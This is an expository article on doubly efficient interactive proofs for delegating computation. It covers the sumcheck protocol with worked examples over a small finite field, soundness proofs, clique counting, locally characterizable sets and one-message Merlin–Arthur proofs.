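# Doubly efficient interactive proofs and the delegation of computation

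## What a doubly efficient interactive proof is

A doubly efficient interactive proof lets a weak computer check an answer from a strong one. The weak computer, the verifier, hands over a long computation. The strong one, the prover, returns a result and answers questions about it, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. The verifier needs far less time than the computation itself would take, and an honest prover needs only moderately more. A dishonest prover almost never gets a wrong answer accepted, whatever it does. The subject is part of computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and communication are needed to solve problems.

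The practical motive is delegation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of the 2008 paper that started the field, describes volunteer projects such as SETI@home and the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which a server sends pieces of a huge task to strangers' machines. A volunteer can report that a stretch of radio data contains no signal, or that a range of numbers contains no Mersenne prime, without having looked. The server could redo the work to check, but then delegating it would save no work. Small devices have the same problem when they rely on larger ones. A door sensor too weak to check the digital signature on an access card can ask a mainframe to do it, but an attacker may control the line between them.

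Below, n is the length of the input, T the number of steps the computation takes, S the memory it uses, and D the depth of a circuit that performs it. The prover's claim always has a yes-or-no form, such as "this program, run on this input, outputs this value".

### Certificates, questions and coins

Some answers come with a certificate that lets others check them. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a graph (a set of points, or vertices, some of them joined by edges) that visits every vertex exactly once. Finding such a route may take very long, but the route itself is a certificate that anyone can check edge by edge. The class NP consists of the problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the input length n.

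Sometimes a certificate is enough to solve the delegation problem. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the example of a clique, a set of vertices all joined to one another. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 8 trillion sets of five vertices, and a server searching by brute force may have to try most of them. If the server finds a clique of five, the client can verify it by checking ten edges. But if the server reports that the graph has no such clique, it has no set of vertices to send the client as evidence.

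Asking the server questions does not help by itself, as Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) shows. If the input and the earlier answers fully determine the verifier's questions, the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one document. That transcript is an ordinary certificate, so the class of provable claims is still NP.

This no longer holds once randomness is allowed. In the textbook's illustration, Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours them into two unmarked cups, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. If she can't tell them apart, she is right half the time, so her chance of passing 50 rounds is 2^(-50), less than one in a quadrillion.

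The same method works on graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other. To check a claim that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no information about which graph the verifier picked, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

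### The definition

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff made this idea precise in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a close variant. Let L be the set of true claims. The verifier V is a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time. A prover is any strategy at all, meaning any rule that turns the conversation so far into a next message. The pair (P, V) is an interactive proof for L with completeness c and soundness s if it meets two conditions:

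- Completeness: for every x in L, V accepts with probability at least c after talking to P.
- Soundness: for every x outside L and every prover strategy P\*, V accepts with probability at most s after talking to P\*.

In the soundness condition the probability is over V's own coin tosses, so V is safe on each false claim separately, not just on a typical one. The customary values are c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, but they matter little. In a protocol where true claims always pass and false ones pass half the time, k repetitions bring the error down to 2^(-k). The two other costs to watch are the number of rounds, or exchanges of messages, and the communication, the total number of bits that the parties send. A protocol is public-coin if the verifier's messages are simply its coin tosses. Such a verifier has no secrets, and its only advantage is that the prover must answer before seeing the next toss.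 (The graph protocol above is not public-coin: a prover who saw the coin would know the answer.)

### IP = PSPACE and its price

The class IP contains every problem that has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains every problem that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then Adi Shamir, proved around 1990 that the two classes are equal.

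One direction is routine, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations with a fixed verifier, one at a time, and compute the prover's best strategy. The other direction was surprising. Its proof turns a computation into a statement about polynomials and checks that statement with sumcheck, a protocol for verifying a sum over exponentially many points. The verifier's time is polynomial in n and S even if the computation runs for exponentially many steps.

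In the original protocols, the prover's running time is 2^(S log S) or more, up to a constant in the exponent, according to *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The real problem is that this bound does not depend on the time T, so even a fast computation can have a very slow prover. A laptop can quickly run a program that uses 1,000 bits of memory and stops after a million steps, but a prover for it would need on the order of 2^10,000 steps, ignoring the constant in the exponent. Even when S is only log n, the bound is n^(log log n), which grows faster than every polynomial.

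Later protocols reduced the exponent in the prover's running time. Cook (2023), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, constructed a protocol whose prover runs in time 2^(O(S)), where O(S) means at most a constant times S, and whose verifier needs only n + S log T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Cook and Rothblum (2023), in *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space*, reached the same prover bound for non-deterministic computations, which may guess as they go. Both provers still take time exponential in the memory, so the protocols remain impractical for a computation with n² steps and n cells of memory.

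For a long time this bothered few people. Complexity theorists wanted to know which claims an interactive proof could establish at all, so they allowed the prover unlimited computing power and named it Merlin, after the wizard. Cryptographers did use provers that run in polynomial time, but these typically held a secret, such as the factors of a large number they had generated themselves. A server working on somebody else's input has no such secret.

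### Two efficiency conditions

In 2008 Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the wizard with what they called a muggle, J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magic. An interactive proof is doubly efficient if

- the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T, the cost of the computation itself, and
- the verifier runs in time far below T, ideally near-linear in n.

Near-linear usually means n times a power of log n. A verifier that reads its whole input cannot do much better. Goldreich also allows a looser meaning, where for every ε > 0 there is a protocol whose verifier takes at most n^(1+ε) steps. Chen and colleagues require only that the verifier be significantly faster than T, which makes the notion meaningful for computations that take more than polynomial time.

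Without the condition on the verifier, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because a verifier allowed T steps can run the computation itself and ignore the prover. The 1985 definition permits this for polynomial-time problems, since it allows the verifier any polynomial amount of time. Without the condition on the prover, Cook's protocol already gives excellent verifiers for computations with modest memory, but no server could do the honest prover's work.

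The limit on computing power applies only to the honest prover. Completeness concerns one prescribed strategy, which must be efficient. Soundness must hold against every strategy, including those of a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Goldreich points out that limiting the honest prover strengthens the claim that a proof system exists, while limiting cheating provers would weaken it. The client therefore doesn't have to guess how much hardware an adversary owns or whether someone will later break a cipher.

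### Two neighbouring notions

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof with enough redundancy that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen places. The PCP theorem states that every true NP statement has such a proof of polynomial length, which can be checked by reading a constant number of places. László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy applied the idea to long computations in 1991. Their verifier runs in time polylogarithmic in the length of the computation (a power of its logarithm), provided the input is encoded with an error-correcting code.

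This works for delegation only if the proof is fixed before the verifier starts asking about it. The string is at least as long as the verifier can receive, and usually much longer, so in practice the server would keep it and look up entries on request. A dishonest server could then make up each entry to suit the questions so far. Goldwasser and colleagues judged that ruling this out over a network would be difficult.

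Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with cryptography. In his protocol, the prover writes the PCP, compresses it with a hash function into a short string, and sends that string before learning which entries the verifier will read. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash. Such collisions exist because the function maps long strings to short ones, but the protocol assumes that nobody can find them in reasonable time.

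Kilian's protocol is an interactive argument. For false claims, there are conversations that would convince the verifier, but finding them takes exorbitant computing power, as Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. This guarantee is usually called computational soundness, and it holds only against cheats that run in polynomial time. The stronger guarantee, statistical soundness, holds against cheats of unlimited power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also use these terms in *How to Avoid Debate*. The weaker guarantee lets Kilian's method yield doubly efficient arguments for every polynomial-time computation, a generality that the known doubly efficient proofs do not have.

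Goldreich shows that proving an argument sound without assumptions would be hard, because the proof would also show that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-size circuits, a major separation in its own right. Suppose a protocol is sound against efficient cheats but not against unlimited ones. The best cheating strategy needs only polynomial memory. If polynomial-size circuits could do everything that polynomial memory can do, an efficient cheat could run that strategy, and the protocol would not be sound.

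### Polynomials over finite fields

Most of the constructions depend on one fact about polynomials over finite fields. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The simplest example is the integers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with arithmetic modulo p. Calculations modulo p are exact, and the results never exceed p − 1.

Let p = 101, and let a table hold the values 1, 2, 3, 4 at the points 0, 1, 2, 3. The polynomial x + 1 passes through all four. If the last entry changes from 4 to 5, the lowest-degree polynomial through the table becomes x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6, with the division done modulo 101. The two polynomials differ by a cubic whose only roots are 0, 1 and 2, so they agree at these three points and disagree at the other 98 points of the field. Comparing the tables at a random entry detects the change 25 percent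 of the time, while comparing the polynomials at a random point of the field detects it about 97 percent of the time.

The polynomial that continues a table in this way is called its low-degree extension. Similarly, with several variables, the table's entries are assigned to the points of a small grid, and the extension is the unique polynomial that matches them there and whose degree in each variable is less than the grid's side length.

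In general, two different polynomials of total degree at most d over a finite field F agree at a uniformly random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. For one variable, it holds because the difference of the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. For more variables, the proof is by induction on the number of variables. Let k be the highest power of the first variable that occurs in the difference. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by induction it vanishes at a random point with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If it does not vanish, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in the first variable, which has at most k roots and so vanishes with probability at most k/|F|.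 The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

The bound does not depend on the number of variables, and the field can be arbitrarily large. With degree 1,000 and a field of about 2^61 elements, each of which fits in a single machine word, the chance of an accidental agreement is below one in a quadrillion.

### Circuits and configurations

To apply polynomials to a computation, we first express it in a form that algebra can describe, such as a Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with at most two inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth D is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to total work, and depth to the time that unlimited parallel hardware would need. For example, the OR of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 gates, which have depth 10 if arranged as a tree and depth 1,023 if arranged as a chain.

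Each gate has an algebraic counterpart that gives the same results on 0 and 1: xy for AND, 1 − x for NOT, and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) for OR. The formulas are also defined for field elements other than 0 and 1, and the verifier will ask its questions at those points.

A circuit as large as the computation is too big for the verifier to read. The constructions therefore require the circuit to be uniform, meaning that a small program can generate it for each input length. In the standard version, log-space uniformity, the program uses memory logarithmic in the size of the circuit. The verifier can then work from the program instead of the full circuit.

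The other description tracks a machine's state step by step. A configuration is the complete state of the machine at one step: the contents of its memory, the position of its head and its internal control state. It takes roughly S bits to write down. A claim about a computation becomes a claim that the machine gets from one configuration to another in T steps, and a prover can support it by supplying configurations from along the way. Configurations one step apart differ only around the head, so a single step is easy to check.

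The direct translation from machine to circuit places these steps one after another, so the circuit has depth at least T however little memory the machine uses. Depth and memory are therefore different measures. Of the known general constructions, the 2008 protocol handles computations with shallow circuits, and a later family handles those that use little memory.

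## The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets a verifier check the value of a sum with too many terms for the verifier to add up. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). The 2008 protocol for shallow circuits runs sumcheck once per circuit layer, and some simpler proof systems need to run it only once. Sumcheck works when the terms of the sum are values of a low-degree polynomial, so we first need a way to turn a table of values into such a polynomial.

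### The multilinear extension

Let f be a table with 2^v entries, each labelled by a string w = (w1, …, wv) of v bits. A polynomial is multilinear if no variable occurs in it with an exponent above 1. The multilinear extension of f, written f̃, is the multilinear polynomial in v variables that takes the value f(w) at every 0/1 point w. It is the low-degree extension for a grid of side length two, and it has an explicit formula:

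f̃(x1, …, xv) = Σ_w f(w) · χ_w(x1, …, xv), where χ_w(x1, …, xv) = Π_i (x_i·w_i + (1 − x_i)(1 − w_i)).

The i-th factor of χ_w is x_i if w_i = 1, and 1 − x_i if w_i = 0. At the point w every factor equals 1, and at any other 0/1 point at least one factor equals 0. The sum therefore matches the table at every 0/1 point. For example, the table with values 1, 2, 3, 4 at the points 00, 01, 10, 11 has the extension 1 + 2·x1 + x2.

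Thaler proves that no other multilinear polynomial does so. Suppose two multilinear polynomials agree at all 0/1 points, and let h be their difference, which is zero at all of those points. If h is not the zero polynomial, pick a term of h with the fewest variables, set those variables to 1 and set all others to 0. Every other term contains a variable that is now 0, so h equals the coefficient of the chosen term, which is not zero. This is a contradiction, so the two polynomials are the same.

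Using many variables keeps the degree low. A one-variable polynomial through the entries of a table of size 2^20, about a million, can have degree as high as 2^20 − 1. The multilinear extension of the same table has 20 variables and total degree at most 20.

### The protocol

Let g be a polynomial in v variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. It may be a multilinear extension or, for instance, a product of several. The prover claims that the values of g at the 2^v points with 0/1 coordinates add up to C:

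C = Σ g(b1, b2, …, bv), over all b1, …, bv in {0, 1}.

The protocol has one round for each variable.

1. The prover sends a polynomial p1(X) in one variable. An honest prover leaves the first variable open and sums over the rest, so that p1(X) = Σ g(X, b2, …, bv).
2. The verifier checks that p1 has degree at most d and that p1(0) + p1(1) = C. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random element r1 of F, the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The prover must now show that p1(r1) = Σ g(r1, b2, …, bv), a sum with half as many terms.
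4. Round i treats the i-th variable in the same way. The prover sends p_i, and the verifier checks its degree and that p_i(0) + p_i(1) = p_(i−1)(r_(i−1)). It then picks a random r_i.
5. After round v there is nothing left to sum. The verifier computes g(r1, …, rv) and accepts if the result equals p_v(r_v).

An honest prover with a true claim passes every check, so completeness is 1. The protocol is public-coin, since the verifier sends only random field elements. It also works for sums over any other set H of field elements, with the verifier adding up the values of p_i over H instead of {0, 1}.

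### A worked example

Take g = x1·x2 + 2·x2·x3 + x3 over the field of 101 elements. Its values at the eight 0/1 points add up to 10, so an honest prover claims 10.

With the first variable left as X, the values of g(X, x2, x3) at the four 0/1 points are 0, 1, X and X + 3, so the prover sends their sum, 2X + 4. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to the claimed sum of 10, and then picks the challenge 5. The polynomial equals 14 at 5, so the prover must now show that the values of g(5, x2, x3) at the four 0/1 points add up to 14.

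The prover sends 12Y + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 13 = 14 and picks 7, where this polynomial equals 85. In the last round the prover sends 15Z + 35. The verifier checks that 35 + 50 = 85 and picks 10, where the polynomial equals 185, or 84 modulo 101. Finally, the verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) = 35 + 140 + 10 = 185, which is also 84 modulo 101, and accepts.

### A prover that claims 11

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. It can't send 2X + 4, because the values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 6, which add up to 10. It needs another polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 3X + 4.

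This passes the check, but 3X + 4 and 2X + 4 agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false claim turns into a true one, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 19 for a sum that is 14. It needs another false polynomial for the second round and another for the third. The table shows one way to continue.

| Round | Challenge | Honest polynomial | Its value at the challenge | False polynomial | Its value at the challenge |
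|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2X + 4 | 14 | 3X + 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 | 12Y + 1 | 85 | 17Y + 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 | 15Z + 35 | 84 | 50Z + 35 | 30 |

The false polynomials pass all three consistency checks: 4 + 7 = 11, 1 + 18 = 19, and 35 + 85 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101. The verifier then computes g(5, 7, 10) = 84, compares it with 30 and rejects.

In each round, exactly one of the 101 possible challenges would have let the prover escape detection. The chance of getting that challenge at least once in three rounds is 1 − (100/101)^3, or about 2.94 percent. No strategy gives the prover a better chance, because two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one point.

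The order of the messages matters. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 58X + 27. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 85, which add up to 11 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 14, the true value.

The degree check matters just as much, as Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger point out in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024). Some polynomial of degree 100 equals 2X + 4 at every field element except 1, where it equals 7 instead of 6, so its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. A verifier that did not check degrees would accept this polynomial, and the prover would then go undetected for 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

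### Soundness

If the claimed sum is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most vd/|F|, whatever the prover does. The proof is by induction on the number of variables v.

Suppose first that g has one variable and the claim is false, so g(0) + g(1) is not C. A polynomial p1 that passes the consistency check satisfies p1(0) + p1(1) = C, so it can't be g. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so the final comparison of p1(r1) with g(r1) succeeds with probability at most d/|F|.

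Now let g have v variables, and assume the bound for polynomials with v − 1. Let s1 be the polynomial that an honest prover would send in the first round. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, while those of p1 add up to the false one, so p1 and s1 differ. They agree at r1 with probability at most d/|F|, in which case the prover can make the verifier accept. Otherwise the prover starts the second round with a false claim about g(r1, x2, …, xv), which has v − 1 variables. By assumption, the verifier accepts that claim with probability at most (v − 1)d/|F|. The two bounds add up to vd/|F|.

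In the example, this bound is 3/101, or 2.97 percent, very close to the true figure. Real protocols use much larger fields. With 40 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2^61 elements, the bound is 120/2^61, which is less than one in ten quadrillion. If the polynomial has a lower degree in some variables than in others, vd can be replaced by the sum of its degrees in each variable.

Garvía Bosshard and colleagues checked the protocol's completeness and soundness in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They were worried about errors in published proof systems, such as one that had affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. Their formal induction needed a slightly more general statement than the usual one, because fixing one variable can make others disappear. For example, the polynomial xy becomes 0 when x = 0.

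Lund and colleagues relied on the same count of roots, but their protocol verified the permanent of an N × N matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to choose a 1 from every row without using any column twice. The verifier replaces a claim about one matrix with claims about smaller matrices and merges these two at a time. To merge claims about matrices C and D, the prover sends the polynomial per(C + x(D − C)), which equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and that of D at x = 1. The verifier checks both values and keeps only the claim about a random x. If either original claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too. László Babai and Lance Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, then found similar protocols for counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. These protocols start from a sum over 0/1 points, as textbook presentations of the technique now do.

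### Costs

A polynomial of degree d is determined by its values at d + 1 points, so the prover can send those values in each round. Over the whole protocol, the prover sends v(d + 1) field elements and the verifier sends v. The verifier's running time is proportional to this communication, plus the time to evaluate g once.

The simplest prover computes each value it sends by adding up terms. In round i, each value is a sum of 2^(v−i) terms, as Goldreich notes, so the prover evaluates g at (d + 1)·2^(v−i) points. This number halves each round, and the total over all v rounds is (d + 1)(2^v − 1) evaluations.

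If g has 40 variables and degree 3, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms. The prover evaluates g about 4.4 trillion times, four times as many as computing the sum alone would require. The verifier receives 160 field elements, or 1,280 bytes if each takes eight, and evaluates g once. Later research considerably reduced the prover's work.

The prover's time is exponential in v, but v is only the logarithm of the number of terms. An honest prover therefore runs in polynomial time if the sum has polynomially many terms and the prover can evaluate g in polynomial time. A sum over all assignments to the n variables of a formula has 2^n terms, so the prover is impractical for large n.

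### The final evaluation

The verifier's challenges do not depend on g. As Thaler points out, the verifier can run its side of the protocol without knowing which polynomial it is checking. It needs an upper bound on the degree in each variable and, at the end, the value of g at the random point (r1, …, rv).

The verifier needs that last value of g to detect a prover that switches polynomials. The prover that claimed 11 followed the protocol honestly for another polynomial, g + x1·x2·x3, whose values at the eight 0/1 points do add up to 11. The checks in each round only compare the prover's messages with one another, so they could not reveal the switch. Wang (2025) explains in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* that if the verifier can't evaluate g, the prover can substitute any other polynomial of low enough degree and prove its sum instead.

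The final evaluation can also lead the verifier to reject a true claim if the prover sends a wrong polynomial along the way. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give an example over the field of seven elements in which the claimed sum and the first message are correct, but in the second round the prover sends 4X instead of X + 5. The values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to the required sum, but the verifier rejects because its final evaluation gives 1 and the prover's polynomial gives 5.

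The random point is almost never one of the 0/1 points where the original problem is defined. If the table lists the outputs of a circuit's gates, for instance, the other points correspond to no gate. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) calls them "virtual gates". How the verifier gets a value at the random point depends on where g comes from.

- If g comes from a short formula, the verifier can replace AND, OR and NOT by their algebraic counterparts and compute the value gate by gate.
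- If g is the multilinear extension of the input itself, the verifier can use the explicit formula. Thaler describes a method that takes time proportional to the length of the table. It builds up the products χ_w one variable at a time, so that entries with the same first few bits share the work.
- If neither is possible, the verifier can ask the prover for the value and check the answer with a further protocol. The 2008 protocol does this from layer to layer until it reaches the input.

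The terms of the original sum do not determine the value of g at the verifier's random point, because many polynomials have the same values at the 0/1 points and different values elsewhere. For instance, adding x1(1 − x1) to g changes no term of the sum, since it is 0 at both 0 and 1, but it changes the value at x1 = 5 by −20. For this reason, Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, proves the last step of the soundness argument on paper. The machine-checked part bounds the error of a chain of sumchecks for polynomials of bounded total degree with the right values at the 0/1 points, but the particular polynomial that the verifier evaluates at its random point need not be the one in that bound.

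Requiring the multilinear extension removes the ambiguity, but its value at a random point usually depends on every entry of the table. In the example, the entry at (1, 1, 1) has weight 5·7·10 = 350 ≡ 47 (mod 101) in the value at (5, 7, 10), so raising that entry from 4 to 5 changes the value from 84 to 30. A verifier that can only look up entries, without a formula for them or a further proof, would generally have to read the whole table to evaluate the extension, and by then it could have added up the entries itself.

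## Proofs that are faster to check than the best known algorithm

Sumcheck gives doubly efficient proofs for many natural problems without a general theory of circuits or machines. Suppose the best known algorithm for a problem takes n^c steps and a verifier can check a proof of the answer in n^b steps. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the proof saves the verifier time if b is smaller than c, and we can measure the saving by comparing the two exponents. New proofs can lower b and new algorithms can lower c. In October 2026, AI systems lowered c for several of the most studied problems.

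### Checking a matrix product

The oldest example needs no proof beyond the answer itself. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the textbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product C in about n² steps. The verifier picks a vector r of random field elements, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, each requiring n² products of numbers.

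If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, which is multiplied by one entry of r. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of that entry makes the row's product with r equal to zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|F|. For n = 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications, while the textbook method takes a trillion.

Faster multiplication algorithms have narrowed this gap. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that n^(ω+ε) steps are enough to multiply two n × n matrices for every ε > 0. The best upper bound on ω was just under 2.372 until October 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model then proved that ω is at most 9/4, with a formal proof in Lean. If ω turns out to be 2, Freivalds' check will save only a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

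### Counting triangles and cliques

In 2017 Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum gave a simple interactive proof that a graph has no clique of a given size, a claim without an obvious certificate. The proof needs only one run of the sumcheck protocol.

Let A be the graph's adjacency table, with A(u, v) = 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise. Label each of the n vertices with log n bits, so that the multilinear extension Ã has 2 log n variables. For triangles, the polynomial is

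g(x, y, z) = Ã(x, y) · Ã(y, z) · Ã(x, z),

where x, y and z each stand for log n variables. At 0/1 points, g equals 1 if the three vertices form a triangle and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all triples is six times the number of triangles, because each triangle appears in six orders. For t-cliques, the polynomial is the product of Ã(z_j, z_k) over all pairs j < k from 1 to t, and its sum is t! times the number of t-cliques. The field needs more than n^t elements, so that a positive count cannot become zero modulo p.

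The prover states the sum, which is zero if the graph has no t-clique, and the parties run sumcheck. The polynomial has t log n variables, and each occurs in t − 1 factors, so the degree in each variable is t − 1. A false claim passes with probability at most t(t − 1) log n/|F|. For the final evaluation, the verifier computes t(t − 1)/2 values of Ã. Each value is a weighted sum over the graph's edges, so the verifier's total time is near-linear in the size of the graph.

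For a graph with 1,024 vertices and t = 5, the protocol has 50 rounds, and the prover sends 250 field elements, or 2,000 bytes. The verifier computes ten weighted sums of about a million entries each, while the sum it is checking has 2^50 terms, about a quadrillion.

Computing the prover's sums directly would take n^t evaluations of g, each with a pass over the edges, but Goldreich shows how to avoid most of this work. In round i, at most i variables have values other than 0 and 1, and the weight χ_w is zero for every table entry that disagrees with the 0/1 variables, so computing a value of Ã involves at most 2^i entries. The sum in that round has n^t/2^i terms, so the round takes about n^t steps. In later rounds, 2^i exceeds the size of the table, but the sum has few enough terms that the prover can make a full pass over the edges for each one.

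An honest prover therefore needs about n^t steps, more than the best known algorithm, which groups the vertices into three blocks and uses fast matrix multiplication. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives that algorithm's time as n^(ωt/3) when 3 divides t, which is n^(3t/4) with the new bound on ω. Checking takes n² steps for both triangles and 6-cliques, while counting takes n^2.25 steps for triangles and n^4.5 for 6-cliques.

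In *Counting t-Cliques* (2018), Goldreich and Rothblum reduced the number of rounds to t − 2. Their prover's main task is to count (t − 1)-cliques in somewhat larger graphs, so a faster counting algorithm also makes the prover faster.

### Locally characterizable sets

The same construction works whenever a claim consists of many small conditions that must all hold. Goldreich and Rothblum call a set of inputs locally characterizable if an input of length n belongs to it exactly when n^c conditions hold, for some constant c, where each condition is a formula of polylogarithmic size that reads polylogarithmically many positions of the input. For example, a graph has no t-clique if every set of t vertices includes a pair without an edge, so there is one condition for each set. Similarly, checking that no three integers in a list add up to zero takes one condition for each triple.

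Each condition has a label w of c log n bits. The number of violated conditions is a sum over all w, and the prover claims that this sum is zero. To turn it into a sum of polynomial values, the protocol replaces the gates of the formulas, including those that compute which input positions a condition reads, with their algebraic counterparts, and replaces each lookup in the input with the input's multilinear extension. At the end of sumcheck, the verifier evaluates this extension at polylogarithmically many points. The verifier runs in near-linear time, and the prover takes about n^(c+1) steps. The protocol can also verify the exact number of violated conditions.

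The protocol takes a logarithmic number of rounds if the sum runs over 0/1 points. If each variable instead ranges over a set of h field elements, the number of rounds falls to about log n/log h, but both parties' running times grow by a factor of about h. With h = n^ε, the number of rounds is constant and the verifier takes about n^(1+ε) steps.

All-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every pair of vertices in a weighted graph, also fits this form. The prover sends a table D of distances and, for each starting vertex, a tree of shortest paths. The verifier follows the trees in about n² steps and confirms that a path of each claimed length exists, so no entry of D is too small. No entry is too large if D(u, w) is at most D(u, v) plus the weight of the edge from v to w, for every u, v and w. The verifier can check these n³ local conditions by sumcheck in about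 n² steps, which is near-linear in the size of the table.

Goldreich and Rothblum extended the method to conditions of the form "for every w there is a w′". For example, a graph has no dominating set of size t if, for every t vertices, some vertex is neither among them nor adjacent to any of them. The verifier still runs in near-linear time. The best known algorithms for finding a dominating set of size t take n^(t+o(1)) steps for t ≥ 7, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026).

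### Proofs in one message

Sumcheck needs many rounds because the prover must commit to each polynomial before it sees the next challenge. *Strong ETH Breaks with Merlin and Arthur* (Ryan Williams, 2016) constructs Merlin–Arthur proofs, which consist of a single message. The verifier tosses its coins only after receiving the message, so the prover still can't adapt to them.

Williams's method checks many evaluations of one polynomial at once. Counting orthogonal vectors is a good example. The input consists of two lists A and B, each with n vectors of d bits, and two vectors are orthogonal if no position holds a 1 in both. For a vector x, the polynomial

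P(x) = Σ_(b in B) Π_i (1 − x_i·b_i)

counts the vectors in B orthogonal to x. One evaluation takes about nd steps, so evaluating P on every vector in A takes about n²d.

We number the vectors in A from 0 to n − 1. For each position i, let Φ_i be the polynomial of degree less than n whose value at j is the i-th bit of vector j. Then R(z) = P(Φ_1(z), …, Φ_d(z)) is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most (n − 1)d, and its values at 0, …, n − 1 are the required counts.

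1. The prover sends a polynomial Q of degree at most (n − 1)d and claims that it equals R.
2. The verifier picks a random field element z, computes R(z) from the definition, and rejects if Q(z) is different.
3. The verifier computes Q(0), …, Q(n − 1) with a fast algorithm for evaluating a polynomial at many points, and adds them up.

All of this takes about nd steps, up to logarithmic factors, and a wrong Q passes with probability at most (n − 1)d/|F|.

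For instance, let A contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let B contain (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then Φ_1 = 1 − z, Φ_2 = z and R(z) = (1 − z) + z(1 − z) = 1 − z². Since R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, there is one orthogonal pair. A prover that claims there is none must send a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at both 0 and 1. In the field of 101 elements, such a polynomial agrees with 1 − z² at no more than two points.

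The same proof works for counting the solutions of logical formulas. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables and negated variables. We split its n variables into two halves. For each assignment to either half, we write a vector with one bit per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. An assignment to the first half and one to the second together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal.

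*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) illustrates this with the formula (x1 ∨ y1) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ y2) ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬y1). The assignment x = (0, 1) has the vector (1, 0, 0), and y = (1, 0) has the vector (0, 1, 1). The vectors are orthogonal, and the combined assignment satisfies all three clauses. If y = (0, 0) instead, its vector is (1, 1, 0). Both vectors then have a 1 in the first position, so the first clause fails.

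Each list has 2^(n/2) vectors, so the verifier can check the number of solutions in about 2^(n/2) steps, while trying every assignment takes 2^n. Williams gave similar proofs for more general circuits, and proofs for counting k-cliques that take n^(k/2+O(1)) steps to check. Using one message makes the proof longer. For orthogonal vectors, the prover sends about nd field elements, while in sumcheck it sends only polylogarithmically many when d is polylogarithmic.

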